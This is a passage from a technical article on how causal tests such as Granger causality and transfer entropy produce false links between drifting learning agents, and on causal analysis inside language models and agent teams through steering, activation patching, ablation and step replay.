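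The false links also appear without agents. Papadopoulos and Psannis generated sequences of coin tosses whose probability fell from 0.50 to about 0.02, and the test linked all 2,000 pairs. With the probability held constant at the same overall average, it linked 5.8 percent. It also linked every pair in which one probability rose while the other fell, and 73 percent of pairs whose probabilities wandered slowly up and down.

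The 23.5 percent that remained under constant exploration probably comes from learning itself, which also changes how an agent behaves. For agents that used a neural network instead of a table of estimates, the rate under constant exploration was 44 percent. With the usual schedule, their rate was 100 percent on the full record and 1.5 percent after the transient.

Conditioning on other agents doesn't remove the false links. Papadopoulos and Psannis added the actions of one and then two further agents, also from separate runs, and the test still linked all 2,000 pairs each time. Training time is the common driver, and another agent's last action is only one more noisy indicator of it.

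### A correct answer to a different question

A permutation test checks whether the source's values are *exchangeable*, which means that any other order would have been just as likely. A drifting agent's actions are not exchangeable, because its random actions are concentrated early in the run, so the test correctly rejects that hypothesis. But an arrow in a causal graph is supposed to mean that one agent affects the other, and the rejection doesn't show whether it does.

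Statisticians know this gap from other settings. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) explains that permutation tests have exactly the right error rate when observations are independent and identically distributed, but that when they test only for zero autocorrelation, the error rate can be "shockingly different from the nominal level", even in very long records. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) deliberately applies a permutation test to random walks to measure how far its error rate departs from the nominal level. It uses the walks' individual steps, which are exchangeable, as a valid control.

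The dependence in the pooled data is real too. If we knew A's action in a randomly chosen round, but not when the round took place, we could better guess what B did next. Papadopoulos and Psannis attribute this dependence to pooling the rounds, not to the agents. In Granger's terms, the arrow is correct relative to a set of signals that excludes time.

### Surrogates that keep the drift

Random shuffling is the crudest way to make a surrogate. A common alternative is the circular shift, which moves the whole source record by a random number of steps and wraps the end around to the beginning. This keeps the patterns within the source and changes only its alignment with the target.

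Shifts work well on stationary data. Physicists use them to judge whether two gravitational-wave detectors have picked up the same event or were disturbed at the same moment by chance. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2025) describes the shifted comparisons as a "control group" and proves a limit on false positives when both data streams are stationary. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) requires only one of the two series to be stationary. Harris simulated 1,000 pairs of independent series that tended to stay in the same state for several steps. A standard test that ignores time found dependence in most of the pairs, while his shift test found it in only 10. The shift test also detected dependence in 869 of 1,000 dependent pairs.

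Both learning agents drift, so neither guarantee applies. In Papadopoulos and Psannis's data, testing against circular shifts gave false-positive rates of 100 percent in the Public Goods Game and 98.2 percent in the congestion game. The shift removes most of the false dependence, as it does with the pulse shared by two signals, so the value from the unshifted data still looks significant.

Another family of surrogates uses the Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) gives the basic method: transform the data, randomize the phase of each wave, and transform back. The result has the same linear autocorrelation as the original. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) describes a refinement that also maps the result back onto the original values by rank, so that the surrogate contains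 the same numbers. That paper also warns of a "nonstationarity trap", because these surrogates are stationary even when the data are not. Timmer explains in *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* that stationarity is part of the null hypothesis in such a test. A significant result may therefore mean only that the data drifted.

Some surrogates keep the drift. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes one method that cuts the record into roughly stationary segments, makes a surrogate of each and joins the surrogates together. The small-shuffle method moves each value only a short distance in time. A truncated Fourier surrogate randomizes only the waves above a chosen cutoff frequency. According to *On detecting determinism and nonlinearity in microelectrode recording signals* (2010), too low a cutoff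 loses the trend, while too high a cutoff produces surrogates almost identical to the data. Analysts developed these methods mainly to look for nonlinear structure within a single series, and nobody seems to have tried them on the null pairs from the two games.

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend a simpler method based on the same idea. They divide training into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffle the source only within each block. In the example of A and B, shuffling A's moves within each half of training preserves A's cooperation rates of 50% in the first half and 10% in the second. The shuffled copies then also have a transfer entropy of about 0.02 bits, so the real value is no longer unusual.

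On the full record, this reduced the false-positive rate to 5.25 percent in the Public Goods Game and 5.50 percent in the congestion game. In a smaller run of 200 pairs, the rate was 78 percent with four blocks and 16.5 percent with eight, but between 2 and 5.5 percent at every setting tested from 16 to 256 blocks.

### The remedies compared

Block shuffling changes only the comparison. One can instead change the statistic, by adding the block number Z to the conditions:

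$$T_{A \to B \mid Z} = I(B_{t+1};\, A_t \mid B_t, Z_t).$$

This is the information that A's last action adds about B's next action, given B's last action and the approximate stage of training. Papadopoulos and Psannis combined it with shuffling within blocks.

The first public-goods runs had one learner and an agent that always defected, while the congestion runs had four learners. After a reviewer asked about this difference, Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the Public Goods Game with four learners. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 null pairs that each remedy wrongly reported as linked.

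| Remedy | Public goods, one learner | Public goods, four learners | Congestion, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the transient | 3.05 | 8.20 | 11.80 |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25 | 9.80 | 5.50 |
| Condition on training time | 5.05 | 20.25 | 8.55 |

Most of the apparent difference between the games came from the number of learners. With four learners in the Public Goods Game, no remedy brings the false-positive rate down to 5 percent, and the small gap between dropping the transient and shuffling within blocks could be due to chance. Papadopoulos and Psannis don't know what causes the excess, but they hypothesize that learners that keep adapting to one another may never settle down.

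They checked for remaining drift with the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that a series is stationary. After the transient, 95.7 percent of the series passed in the public-goods runs with one learner, 43.7 percent in those with four, and 56.8 percent in the congestion runs. Within the congestion game, seeds with more stationary series had fewer false positives. With the transient dropped, the false-positive rate was 6.4 percent for seeds where at least five of the six series passed and 13.3 percent for the others. But the four-learner public-goods runs had the smallest share of series that passed and still had a lower false-positive rate than the congestion runs, so the share that passes doesn't predict how many arrows will be false.

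Differencing, the economists' usual repair, did as well as anything else in the one-learner game, with a rate of 5.0 percent on 200 pairs. But it tests whether changes in one agent's action predict changes in the other's, which is not the question the analyst asked. Subtracting a local average, another obvious repair, does nothing to a series of zeros and ones if the analyst then rounds the result back to two values, because every 1 stays above its local average and every 0 stays below it.

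An analyst who can train many copies of a system can avoid pooling over time. The analyst estimates transfer entropy across runs at each round, then averages the estimates over rounds. Surrogates are made by pairing each target series with a source series from a different run, so every series keeps its own drift. This method gave one false positive in 30 tests in the Public Goods Game and two in 30 in the congestion game. Each test needed 50 runs in the first game and 30 in the second, so the method takes a lot of computation, and 30 tests per game are too few to compare it with methods that take less.

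### Can the corrected tests still find a link?

A test that never reported a link would make no errors on null pairs, so Papadopoulos and Psannis added real links of known strength to the same kind of pairs. With probability c, they replaced the target's action with the source's previous action. The table gives the percentage of 200 pairs that each method reported as linked in the one-learner Public Goods Game.

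| Share of actions copied (c) | Shuffle whole record | Drop the transient | Condition on time | Shuffle within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 15.5 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 39.5 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 82.5 |
| 0.08 | 100 | 82.0 | 98.0 | 100 |

The uncorrected test reports a link whether or not one exists, so its perfect detection rate is worthless. Block shuffling does best among the other methods. When 4 percent of actions are copies, it finds 82.5 percent of the links, while conditioning finds 58.0 percent on the same data. Block shuffling also had the fewest false positives in the first row, so its higher detection rate isn't simply due to leniency. In the congestion game, at the same strength, block shuffling found 89 percent of the links and conditioning found 61 percent.

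The comparison with dropping the transient is less fair because that method analyzes only settled agents. They rarely change their actions, so a copied action carries less information. When links are so weak that only 2 percent of actions are copies, all three methods miss more than half of the links, so a missing arrow is poor evidence that two agents are independent.

Ignoring small effects would not fix the ordinary test, because a false link can be larger than a real one. The false links here measured about 0.012 bits, while a real link that copied 16 percent of actions measured only about 0.005 bits on the settled part of the run. The size of a false link depends on how much the agents drift, and collecting more rounds of the same drift won't shrink it.

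Papadopoulos and Psannis tried such a cutoff on matches between two learners and three fixed strategies. Each match had six genuine predictive links, which ran through the publicly announced number of cooperators. A cutoff high enough to remove every false positive also removed 21.7 percent of the genuine links. Dropping the transient instead removed only 7 of the 600 genuine links.

### Slow influence and fast drift

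Agents in null pairs from separate runs certainly did not influence each other, but an engineer usually has only one run, in which all the agents share an environment. Papadopoulos and Psannis got null pairs within a single match by adding agents that ignore everything they observe and cooperate with a steadily falling probability. Nothing can influence such an agent, so every arrow into it is false.

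The uncorrected test reported influence in all pairs of these agents and in 94 percent of pairs running from a learner to one of them. Block shuffling reduced these rates to 6.7 and 5.5 percent, and dropping the transient reduced them to 3.5 and 5.7 percent.

In the other direction the influence can be real, because the learners see how many agents cooperated. Block shuffling found 43 percent of these links and dropping the transient found 57.5 percent, whereas block shuffling found more in the copying experiment. The source's behavior changes slowly, so much of its influence on the learners is also slow. Shuffling within a block preserves these slow changes, so the surrogates show much of the same dependence as the real data, and the method can't be used to distinguish a slow influence from a shared drift. Differencing was similarly weak on the cointegrated series, where the link worked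 through slow adjustment.

Block shuffling can also report false links when drift is too fast. When Papadopoulos and Psannis made the coin-toss probability change noticeably within a block, the method's false-positive rate rose from 6.5 to 31.75 percent. Blocks must be short enough that little drift occurs within each one, but the test may then miss a link that takes longer than a block to act. Choosing the block length therefore requires some idea of how fast the agents change and how fast they influence each other.

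### From small games to deployed models

The agents in the study were small learners, not language models, and nearly all had two possible actions. The test used only one past step. With continuous actions, the uncorrected test still falsely linked 39 of 40 null pairs, but 40 pairs were too few to rank the remedies. Papadopoulos and Psannis did not test training methods in which one shared component evaluates all the agents. Such a component could be another source of common drift.

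The 100 percent rate is therefore not an estimate for deployed models, which often have fixed weights and no exploration schedule. Papadopoulos and Psannis also exclude from their claim runs analyzed after the agents have converged. But the coin-toss experiment suggests that a test can report false influence even when weights are fixed. Two components could both become more active as a conversation grows longer or as more users arrive, and a test on the whole log could then report influence between them even if neither affects the other. It is unknown how often this happens in practice.

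The remedies may also be harder to apply there. In the games, the experimenters set the exploration schedule and could work out when exploration reached its minimum, but users' requests change during a week without a set schedule. Papadopoulos and Psannis have no reliable remedy for a single log with drift from an unknown source, and they describe this case as open.

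## Causal graphs inferred from signals inside language models and agent systems

Papadopoulos and Psannis could count false arrows because their agents had never interacted, so any arrow inferred between them had to be false. Nobody knows the true causal graph inside a language model, but engineers can restart a model from a recorded state, change one thing and observe the result. Researchers have begun to infer causal graphs from language models and from teams of agents built on them, and some use such experiments much more than others.

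### Twelve symptoms in a language model

One theory of mental illness holds that symptoms keep one another going. Guilt lowers mood, low mood brings hopelessness, and hopelessness adds to the guilt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for such loops in twelve models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They do not claim that the models feel anything. They chose six symptoms of depression, such as guilt and low self-esteem, and six of mania, such as grandiosity and hostility.

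A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Lee and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a few interpretable parts, so that each of twelve parts responded to one symptom. They could also push the text towards a symptom by adding that symptom's direction to the activations while the model generated text, which is called steering.

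Each model answered the same 30 questions about itself at each of 50 steps. For each question, it received the other 29 questions with its answers from the previous step, but not its previous answer to that question. The researchers steered one symptom for the first 25 steps, only in the answers to the four questions most closely related to it, and then ran another 25 steps without steering. They ran ten trials for each symptom.

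Steering one depression symptom raised the other depression symptoms, and steering one mania symptom raised the other mania symptoms. The effects between the two groups were weaker. Many symptoms stayed high after the steering stopped. The runs differed only in what the researchers steered, so a drift common to all of them can't explain why steering guilt and steering hostility led to different groups of symptoms. The model also can't have kept a symptom high by copying its last answer to the same question. The experiment therefore shows directly that steering one symptom has lasting effects, which pass through the other answers.

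It is less clear how much one symptom affects another. A single sentence can express both guilt and low mood, and the training labels allowed for this, so some of the apparent effect may come from sentences that score on both symptoms. Steering also can't show whether an effect is direct, since guilt might lower self-esteem only through depressed mood.

### What the fitted graph adds

Lee and colleagues found the routes with J-PCMCI+, a version of PCMCI for data from several contexts, here the twelve steering conditions. They analyzed only the 25 steered steps, which gave 2,880 transitions, and allowed arrows between symptoms only from one step to the next. They kept an arrow if it appeared in at least 70 percent of 1,000 resamples of the data. The graph for Qwen3-32B had many loops among depression symptoms and among mania symptoms, and few links between the two groups.

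They then trained a small neural network to predict each symptom from its parents in the graph, nudged one parent at a time, and averaged the change in the prediction. They call this average the average intervention effect, but they intervene on the fitted network, not on the language model, so if the graph is wrong, these numbers are wrong too.

Unlike the steering results, the graph relies on two assumptions: that the links stay constant and that no unmeasured variable drives several symptoms. Lee and colleagues call the second assumption strong and often hard to justify. It is doubtful here because the model passes 30 full answers from each step to the next, while the analysis includes only twelve numbers. For example, an increasingly dramatic tone could persist in the text and raise several symptoms together.

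A third assumption is that steering a symptom directly changes only that symptom's score. Suppose that steering guilt also directly adds 2 points to the scores for both depressed mood and low self-esteem, and that neither of these affects the other. If all other variation is noise with variance 1, an ordinary Granger test with one lag on all 2,880 transitions gives an F of about 107 in each direction. Each score helps predict the other because it indicates whether the data come from a run in which guilt was steered, just as each signal in the level-shift example indicated the date. J-PCMCI+ uses a different test, but because it makes this assumption, it can't attribute the rise in both scores to steering guilt.

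Lee and colleagues describe no unsteered runs, drift checks or null pairs for the graph. Their significance test shuffles the residuals of a regression, so it is less vulnerable to drift than shuffling the raw signals, but it still fails if the residuals contain some of the early rise in symptoms. Resampling whole trials doesn't solve this, because the same rise can occur in every trial. Lee and colleagues could make null pairs from their existing data by pairing guilt from one trial with low self-esteem from another that had the same steering.

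The inferred graphs were also denser in larger models. Symptoms reached higher levels in those models, and stronger signals make links easier to detect, so the extra arrows don't necessarily mean that larger models have more connections. For now, the evidence that symptoms spread is much better than the evidence for any particular arrow.

### Finding the step at which a team of agents failed

Engineers who run teams of agents usually want to know what went wrong when a task fails. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies causal discovery to logs of failed tasks. Such logs are nonstationary and affected by many hidden common causes, such as the difficulty of the task or a slow outside service. To address this, the method conditions every independence test on a context vector, a learned summary of the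 task, the settings and the course of the run.

They tested the method on Who&When, a collection of 184 failures in which people had marked the decisive step. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method identified that step.

| Method | Automatically generated systems (5–10 steps) | Hand-built systems (5–130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Best result from asking a language model | 25.5 | 7.0 |
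| Ma and colleagues | 36.2 | 18.2 |

The method still misses the decisive step most of the time, and these figures are uncertain because Ma and colleagues set aside only a tenth of the failures for testing. That is about 18 failures, so one more correct answer could change a result by several points. The method did less well at naming the responsible agent. On the automatically generated systems, it was right 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for a language model that read the whole log at once.

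These scores also don't measure whether the arrows are correct, since a wrong graph can still lead to the right step. The direction of the arrows is particularly doubtful. Ma and colleagues argue that causality runs opposite to the flow of data, so they reverse the arrows. But in their own example, one agent passes bad data to a second agent, whose analysis then fails, so both the data and the causal influence go from the first agent to the second. Reversed arrows don't point from cause to effect, though they may help trace a failure back to its source.

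Accuracy on the generated systems fell from 36.2 to 22.3 percent without the context vector. This suggests that accounting for shared conditions improves accuracy, but it can't show that the vector captures all of them.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues repaired the step that the method identified as the cause of the failure, then reran the task from there. The success rate on 50 failed tasks rose from 15.4 to 37.8 percent, compared with 18.3 percent after random changes. This intervention shows that the diagnoses are useful. They didn't test repairs based on a language model's diagnosis, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires causal discovery.

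*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluated on the same benchmark, uses a language model instead of statistical tests to assess from the log whether each earlier step was necessary and sufficient for a later one. This improved step-level accuracy by up to 8.27 percent over earlier methods. But the method doesn't rerun the system with a step removed, so an arrow in its graph is only a prediction, based on the log, of what would happen without that step.

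Causal discovery has also done poorly on logs from ordinary software. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) compared Granger's test and three other causal discovery methods with a simple control based on the largest anomaly. The control included the true cause among its top three candidates 64.3 percent of the time, and all four causal methods did worse. All five methods were given the type of measurement to search. Without that information, the control's success rate fell to 14.3 percent, close to chance.

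### Running the step again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns a failed agent run from a chosen step instead of inferring a graph from logs. The software restores the exact state before that step, lets the agent choose again, and continues the run to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how often the run still fails. If the new runs often succeed, the outcome depended on what happened from that step onwards.

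Rerunning the agent from a given step also repeats all its later choices. Suppose only the second of three decisions matters, and it goes wrong 30 percent of the time, including in the recorded run. Rerunning from the second decision cuts the failure rate from 100 to 30 percent, but so does rerunning from the first, because the agent then makes the second decision again. Rerunning from the third changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which rerunning still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is the second.

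This method can miss an agent that makes the same bad choice every time, because repeating the choice changes nothing and the step looks harmless. The software can also force a different action, which would reveal the problem, but someone has to decide which action to try.

Replays aren't always exact either. Models on shared servers can give different answers to identical input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on what else the server is processing. Shah's software reports how often a replay matches the original. A local model with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

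Shah tested the method on simulated systems with known causes, and it identified the decisive step. The demonstrations used mock tools, since repeating a real refund a hundred times would be expensive. Replay will therefore require a copy of the environment for many deployed agents, and the accuracy of its results will depend on how closely the copy matches the original.

### Do the older failures carry over?

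Nobody seems to have measured how often each failure in the earlier sections produces false arrows in causal graphs inferred from language model logs. For most of these failures, we know that the necessary conditions exist and can only infer that false arrows result.

Agent systems are certain to have shared inputs. In Shah's description, each decision depends on the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in which an agent's memory takes in every action and its result, then influences later decisions. If a new instruction affects the planning agent immediately and the reviewing agent a step later, it is a common driver with two delays, as in the earlier example, and we should expect a false arrow from planner to reviewer.

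Ma and colleagues' context vector may be an inaccurate summary of the context. If so, conditioning on it would weaken the false arrow without removing it, as conditioning on the noisy copy of the common driver did.

Conditioning on the complete context can instead hide a real link. If the planner influences the reviewer by writing a message, that message is part of the context. Once the analysis includes it, the planner's own signal adds no predictive information. The analyst should include the parts of the context that the planner didn't write, such as the user's instructions, but later user messages may be replies to the planner, so including them could also hide its influence.

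**Tool latency and timestamps.** Recording a cause late can reverse an arrow in the graph, and tool calls can be recorded late. Suppose a search tool sends results to an agent as it finds them but writes its log entry only when the search ends. The agent's reaction may then appear in the log before the search that caused it. How often this happens in agent logs is unknown.

Engineers can avoid the problem more easily than neuroscientists can, by recording which message each call read instead of relying on timestamps. Lee and colleagues avoided it by letting each answer depend only on answers from the previous step.

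A slow server can also delay many agents at once. If the signals are response times, the server's load is a common driver, and recording the order of messages won't remove its effect.

When a user moves from writing code to planning a holiday, many signals change together, as in the level-shift example. Signals can also vary together across runs, even if the task stays the same within each run. A ten-step log is too short for a regression, so an analyst has to pool many logs. If difficult tasks make two agents write longer messages, the length of one agent's messages helps predict the length of the other's because it indicates how difficult the task is. This is an inference, but the pooled learning agents and the drop in accuracy without Ma and colleagues' context vector both make it plausible.

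**Context truncation.** A language model can use only a limited amount of text at a time. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) gives a typical range of about 8,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the software must drop or summarize some of the text. If it drops an early instruction, that instruction's direct influence ends at that step, and a Granger test on the whole log averages the periods before and after. This regime shift is unusually easy to handle because the software can record when it happens, and the analyst can split the log there.

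**Averaging over tokens.** Lee and colleagues averaged each symptom's value over the tokens of a sentence and over four layers, then took the highest value in each group of five answers and added the six maximums. If guilt at the fifth word of a sentence leads to low mood at the eighth, the average no longer shows which came first. A feature that reaches 10 on one token of a 50-token sentence and is 0 on the rest has the same average as one that stays at 0.2. The arrows in their graph represent influence between steps, which this averaging preserves, but the totals can't show which answers carried that influence.

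**Measurement noise.** Software can record an activation almost exactly, but most analysts want to follow a feature such as guilt, which they have to estimate. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B, the symptom classifiers scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on a measure that combines precision and recall. When a driving signal is measured with noise, a weak false arrow can appear from the signal it drives back to it. Imperfect classifiers could therefore explain some of the two-way links in such graphs, though nobody has tested this.

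### What the architecture already settles

Most language models are transformers. In a *forward pass*, a transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order for each token, and each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) explains that only the attention layers can move information between positions in the text. In models that generate text, these layers move it only from earlier positions to later ones.

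Within one forward pass, a component can influence another only if it comes earlier in the order of computation and is at the same or an earlier token position. We can therefore list the possible arrows without any data. Layer 20 at the fifth token can't influence layer 10 at the sixth, because attention in layer 10 reads only what the layers below it have computed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may therefore have to recompute something because the earlier result appeared at too high a layer to be available.

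Despite this limit, a late layer can influence an early one at a later position, but only through the text the model generates. The final layer at one position determines the probabilities for the next token, which then enters at the bottom layer.

The architecture fixes the direction of influence inside a forward pass, so there is no need to infer it from recordings. Running a Granger test there can still help check the method's reliability, since any arrow from a later layer to an earlier one at the same position must be a measurement artifact. But the architecture doesn't determine which of the possible paths the model uses for a given input.

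A graph from *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference. It has an arrow between two features in adjacent layers whenever their correlation exceeds 0.9. Correlation has no direction, so the direction of each arrow comes only from the order of the layers. Two such features could be causally linked, or both could respond to the same word. The researchers then removed whole groups of connected features. For most of the concepts and relations they examined, only a few groups had a significant effect on the output. When the model had to translate the word "love", the three most important groups corresponded to that word or to the target language.

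### Why next-token prediction passes the test trivially

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from the tokens before it. Bai points out that Granger's condition therefore holds at every step of generation, as long as the prompt is informative. If removing the prompt changes the probabilities, the prompt Granger-causes the output.

This is true but barely informative, because it would hold both for a model that solves hard problems and for a table that looks up which word most often follows the last one. An arrow from the prompt to the answer only confirms that the model used its input.

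The test can fail in the opposite way for components inside the model. When the weights are fixed, the text so far determines every activation. If the analysis includes all of that text, adding an activation can't improve the best possible prediction of the next token. The conditional Granger measure is then zero for every component, even though these components compute the prediction. If the analyst leaves out most of the text, many of the same components become Granger causes. This is the problem of the two-bit counter on a larger scale, and it means the result depends on the choice of D.

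Layers are also nearly redundant. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes, citing studies of how similar layers are, that each layer contains almost all the information that passes from the layer before it to the layer after it. Adding layer 10 should therefore barely improve a prediction of layer 12 from layer 11. But the residual stream carries layer 10's output upwards, so changing that output could change layer 12 considerably. When signals are this redundant, a Granger causality measure near zero is poor evidence that a component doesn't matter.

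Random token sampling makes the Granger test more informative across generation steps, because when a model samples a less likely token, we can follow the effects of that choice on later steps. A single forward pass normally has no such randomness, so differences between recordings come from differences in the input.

### Patching and ablation

Engineers can create the variation they need inside a model. In *activation patching*, for example, they replace an activation with one from another run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the usual procedure with a sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location.

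1. Run the model on the original sentence and store its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a changed sentence, for instance one about the Colosseum, so that "Paris" is no longer the likely answer. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but insert one activation from the clean run.
4. Measure how much of the original answer returns.

One common measure is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

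where p is the probability of "Paris". If it is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after patching, recovery is 75 percent. *Ablation* is simpler: the engineer removes an activation, or part of one, and measures what the model can no longer do.

Neither method is vulnerable to a hidden common driver in the way a Granger test is. The two runs have the same weights and input and differ only in the patched activation, so the patch caused any change in the output. To check an arrow from component A to component B, the engineer patches A and looks at B's activation, because A might affect the final output through a path that bypasses B.

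*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists activation patching as a counterpart to neuroscience methods such as optogenetics, which uses light to control cells. But neuroscientists can't return a brain to the same state and try again with one cell changed, and economists can't rerun the 1980s with a different money supply.

The main obstacle is the number of components. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that each intervention usually needs its own forward pass, so the computation required grows in proportion to the number of components. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 1,200 attention heads and 76,800 neurons of the kind that researchers commonly patch. Testing each one takes 78,000 forward passes per prompt, and testing every pair takes about three billion. A graph inferred from recordings could still help researchers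 decide which components to patch first.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses a task whose correct solution is known. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so the model has to find that bracket.

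Sharma and colleagues looked for three quantities inside the model: the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and the identity of the bracket to be matched. They used *probes*, simple models trained to read a quantity from the activations. The probes' estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance. The bracket to be matched was easy to find because the second attention layer gave it at least 98 percent of its attention.

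They then removed the directions that encoded distance and compared the fall in accuracy with that from removing the same number of random directions. They also blocked attention to the matching bracket and compared the effect with that of blocking attention to a random position. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on brackets at least ten positions from their partners.

| What the researchers removed | Targeted | Random |
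|---|---|---|
| 2 of 64 directions (distance) | 0 | 20 |
| 8 of 64 directions (distance) | 1.5 | 49 |
| 32 of 64 directions (distance) | 46 | 75 |
| Attention to one position (matching bracket) | 97 | 1 |

Removing the directions for depth had almost no effect either. So the model contains information about depth and distance that it doesn't need at that point to choose the right bracket. Blocking a single attention link, however, destroys its performance.

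A Granger test would probably still produce an arrow from depth to the output. The sequences have a maximum depth, at which the next token is always a closing bracket, so knowing the depth helps predict the next token. Sharma and colleagues didn't run such a test, but their result shows how an arrow could be correct as a statement about prediction even though removing the variable it starts from changes nothing.

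The information may not be entirely unused, though. Removing the same kind of directions from the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, reduced attention to the matching bracket by 78 to 89 percentage points. The probes read the output of the final layer. Perhaps the attention step had already used the information by then, so removing it afterwards made no difference. The accuracy measure also covers only the choice of bracket type, so it wouldn't detect whether a model uses depth to decide when it must close a bracket.

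The same team tested a simple language task in which a verb must agree with its subject despite other nouns in between. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models. The models are tiny and the tasks depend on finding one word, so the result may not extend to tasks that combine many pieces of information.

### Where interventions mislead

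The fourth model in the language task kept working when the researchers blocked the second-layer link, because some information about the subject went through the first layer. Blocking both layers destroyed its performance. An engineer who tried only the first intervention would have wrongly concluded that attention to the subject didn't matter. Larger models have many more possible backup routes, so an ablation with no effect is weaker evidence against an arrow than an ablation with an effect is for it.

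*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) notes that some internal structures may influence the output at later positions without directly affecting the next token. Measuring only the next token would miss their effect.

Large effects can also be misleading. In the bracket experiment, removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 points. Removing part of an activation can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the removed information. Such experiments therefore need a comparison with random removals, as in the table.

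Steering has the same weakness. For each symptom, Lee and colleagues chose the steering strength that produced the largest activation without making the text incoherent. This shows how a model behaves under strong steering, but the links might be much weaker at the activation levels it reaches without steering.

Even perfect recovery after patching can be less informative than it seems. Sharma and colleagues restored 100 percent of the correct behavior by patching the activation just after the second attention layer, but they point out that this was bound to happen because everything after that point is a fixed calculation from the restored activation. Patching at the same position just before that layer was more informative, since it restored almost nothing. Together, the two results locate the critical step in that attention layer.

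Interventions on single components also miss the effects of combinations. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time. If both went wrong in the recorded run, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be held at their recorded choices. With neither step held, the failure rate is 9 percent. Holding one raises it to 30 percent, and holding both raises it to 100 percent. A step therefore adds 21 points if it is held first and 70 if it is held second, for an average of 45.5. Shah's simulation gave 44 and 45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third.

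Similar interactions occur inside language models. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) patched pairs of attention heads in a small version of GPT-2 and measured the effect on gender bias. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects for some pairs and smaller for others. An arrow with a single strength can't represent this, because each head's effect depends on what else the engineer has changed.

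Testing every combination is impossible in practice because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. Yan and colleagues instead let each component be partly patched, so they can use gradients to search for an influential set. On one bias dataset with GPT-2 Medium, this was 229 times faster than adding the best component one at a time, and the results were almost as good.

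## How to use a Granger test as a baseline for a learned graph

A baseline is a simple method that a more complicated one has to beat. Granger's test suits this role because it takes little compute and its failures are well known. Some toolkits already include it. *Composable Causality* (2026), for example, offers a linear F test on every pair of signals as one of its reference methods.

A learned graph should predict the results of interventions better than a Granger graph does. The Granger graph is also the baseline for how well the learned graph omits arrows where no influence exists. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a graph with an arrow between every pair misses no links, but it has a false arrow wherever no influence exists.

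Predictions about interventions need a separate test because a Granger relation is "not automatically an intervention claim" (Zheng, Verma et al., *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, 2026). The baseline also has to be a well-designed Granger test. On a record that included training, the ordinary shuffled test linked nearly every pair of agents that had never met, so any method that sometimes left out an arrow would have beaten it. A fairer baseline conditions on the other signals, allows for known schedules, and shuffles only within short blocks of time.

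Both graphs should come from the same recordings, because better recordings can improve predictions even if the graph doesn't help. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) analyzed 1,240 networks trained to predict what happens next in three coordination games. The agents in the training data acted at random some of the time, and Ghosh varied how often. Most of the networks received a causal graph inferred from the same data.

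Networks with more accurate graphs made better predictions when the agents later behaved in unfamiliar ways, with a correlation of 0.62. But among networks whose data contained the same amount of randomness, the correlation vanished, and a network with no graph predicted equally well. Random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. The graph did help when a network's input covered only part of the game, and corrupting the graph increased the errors in every group of environments. A learned graph should therefore also have to beat a predictor that uses no graph.

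### How many false arrows to expect

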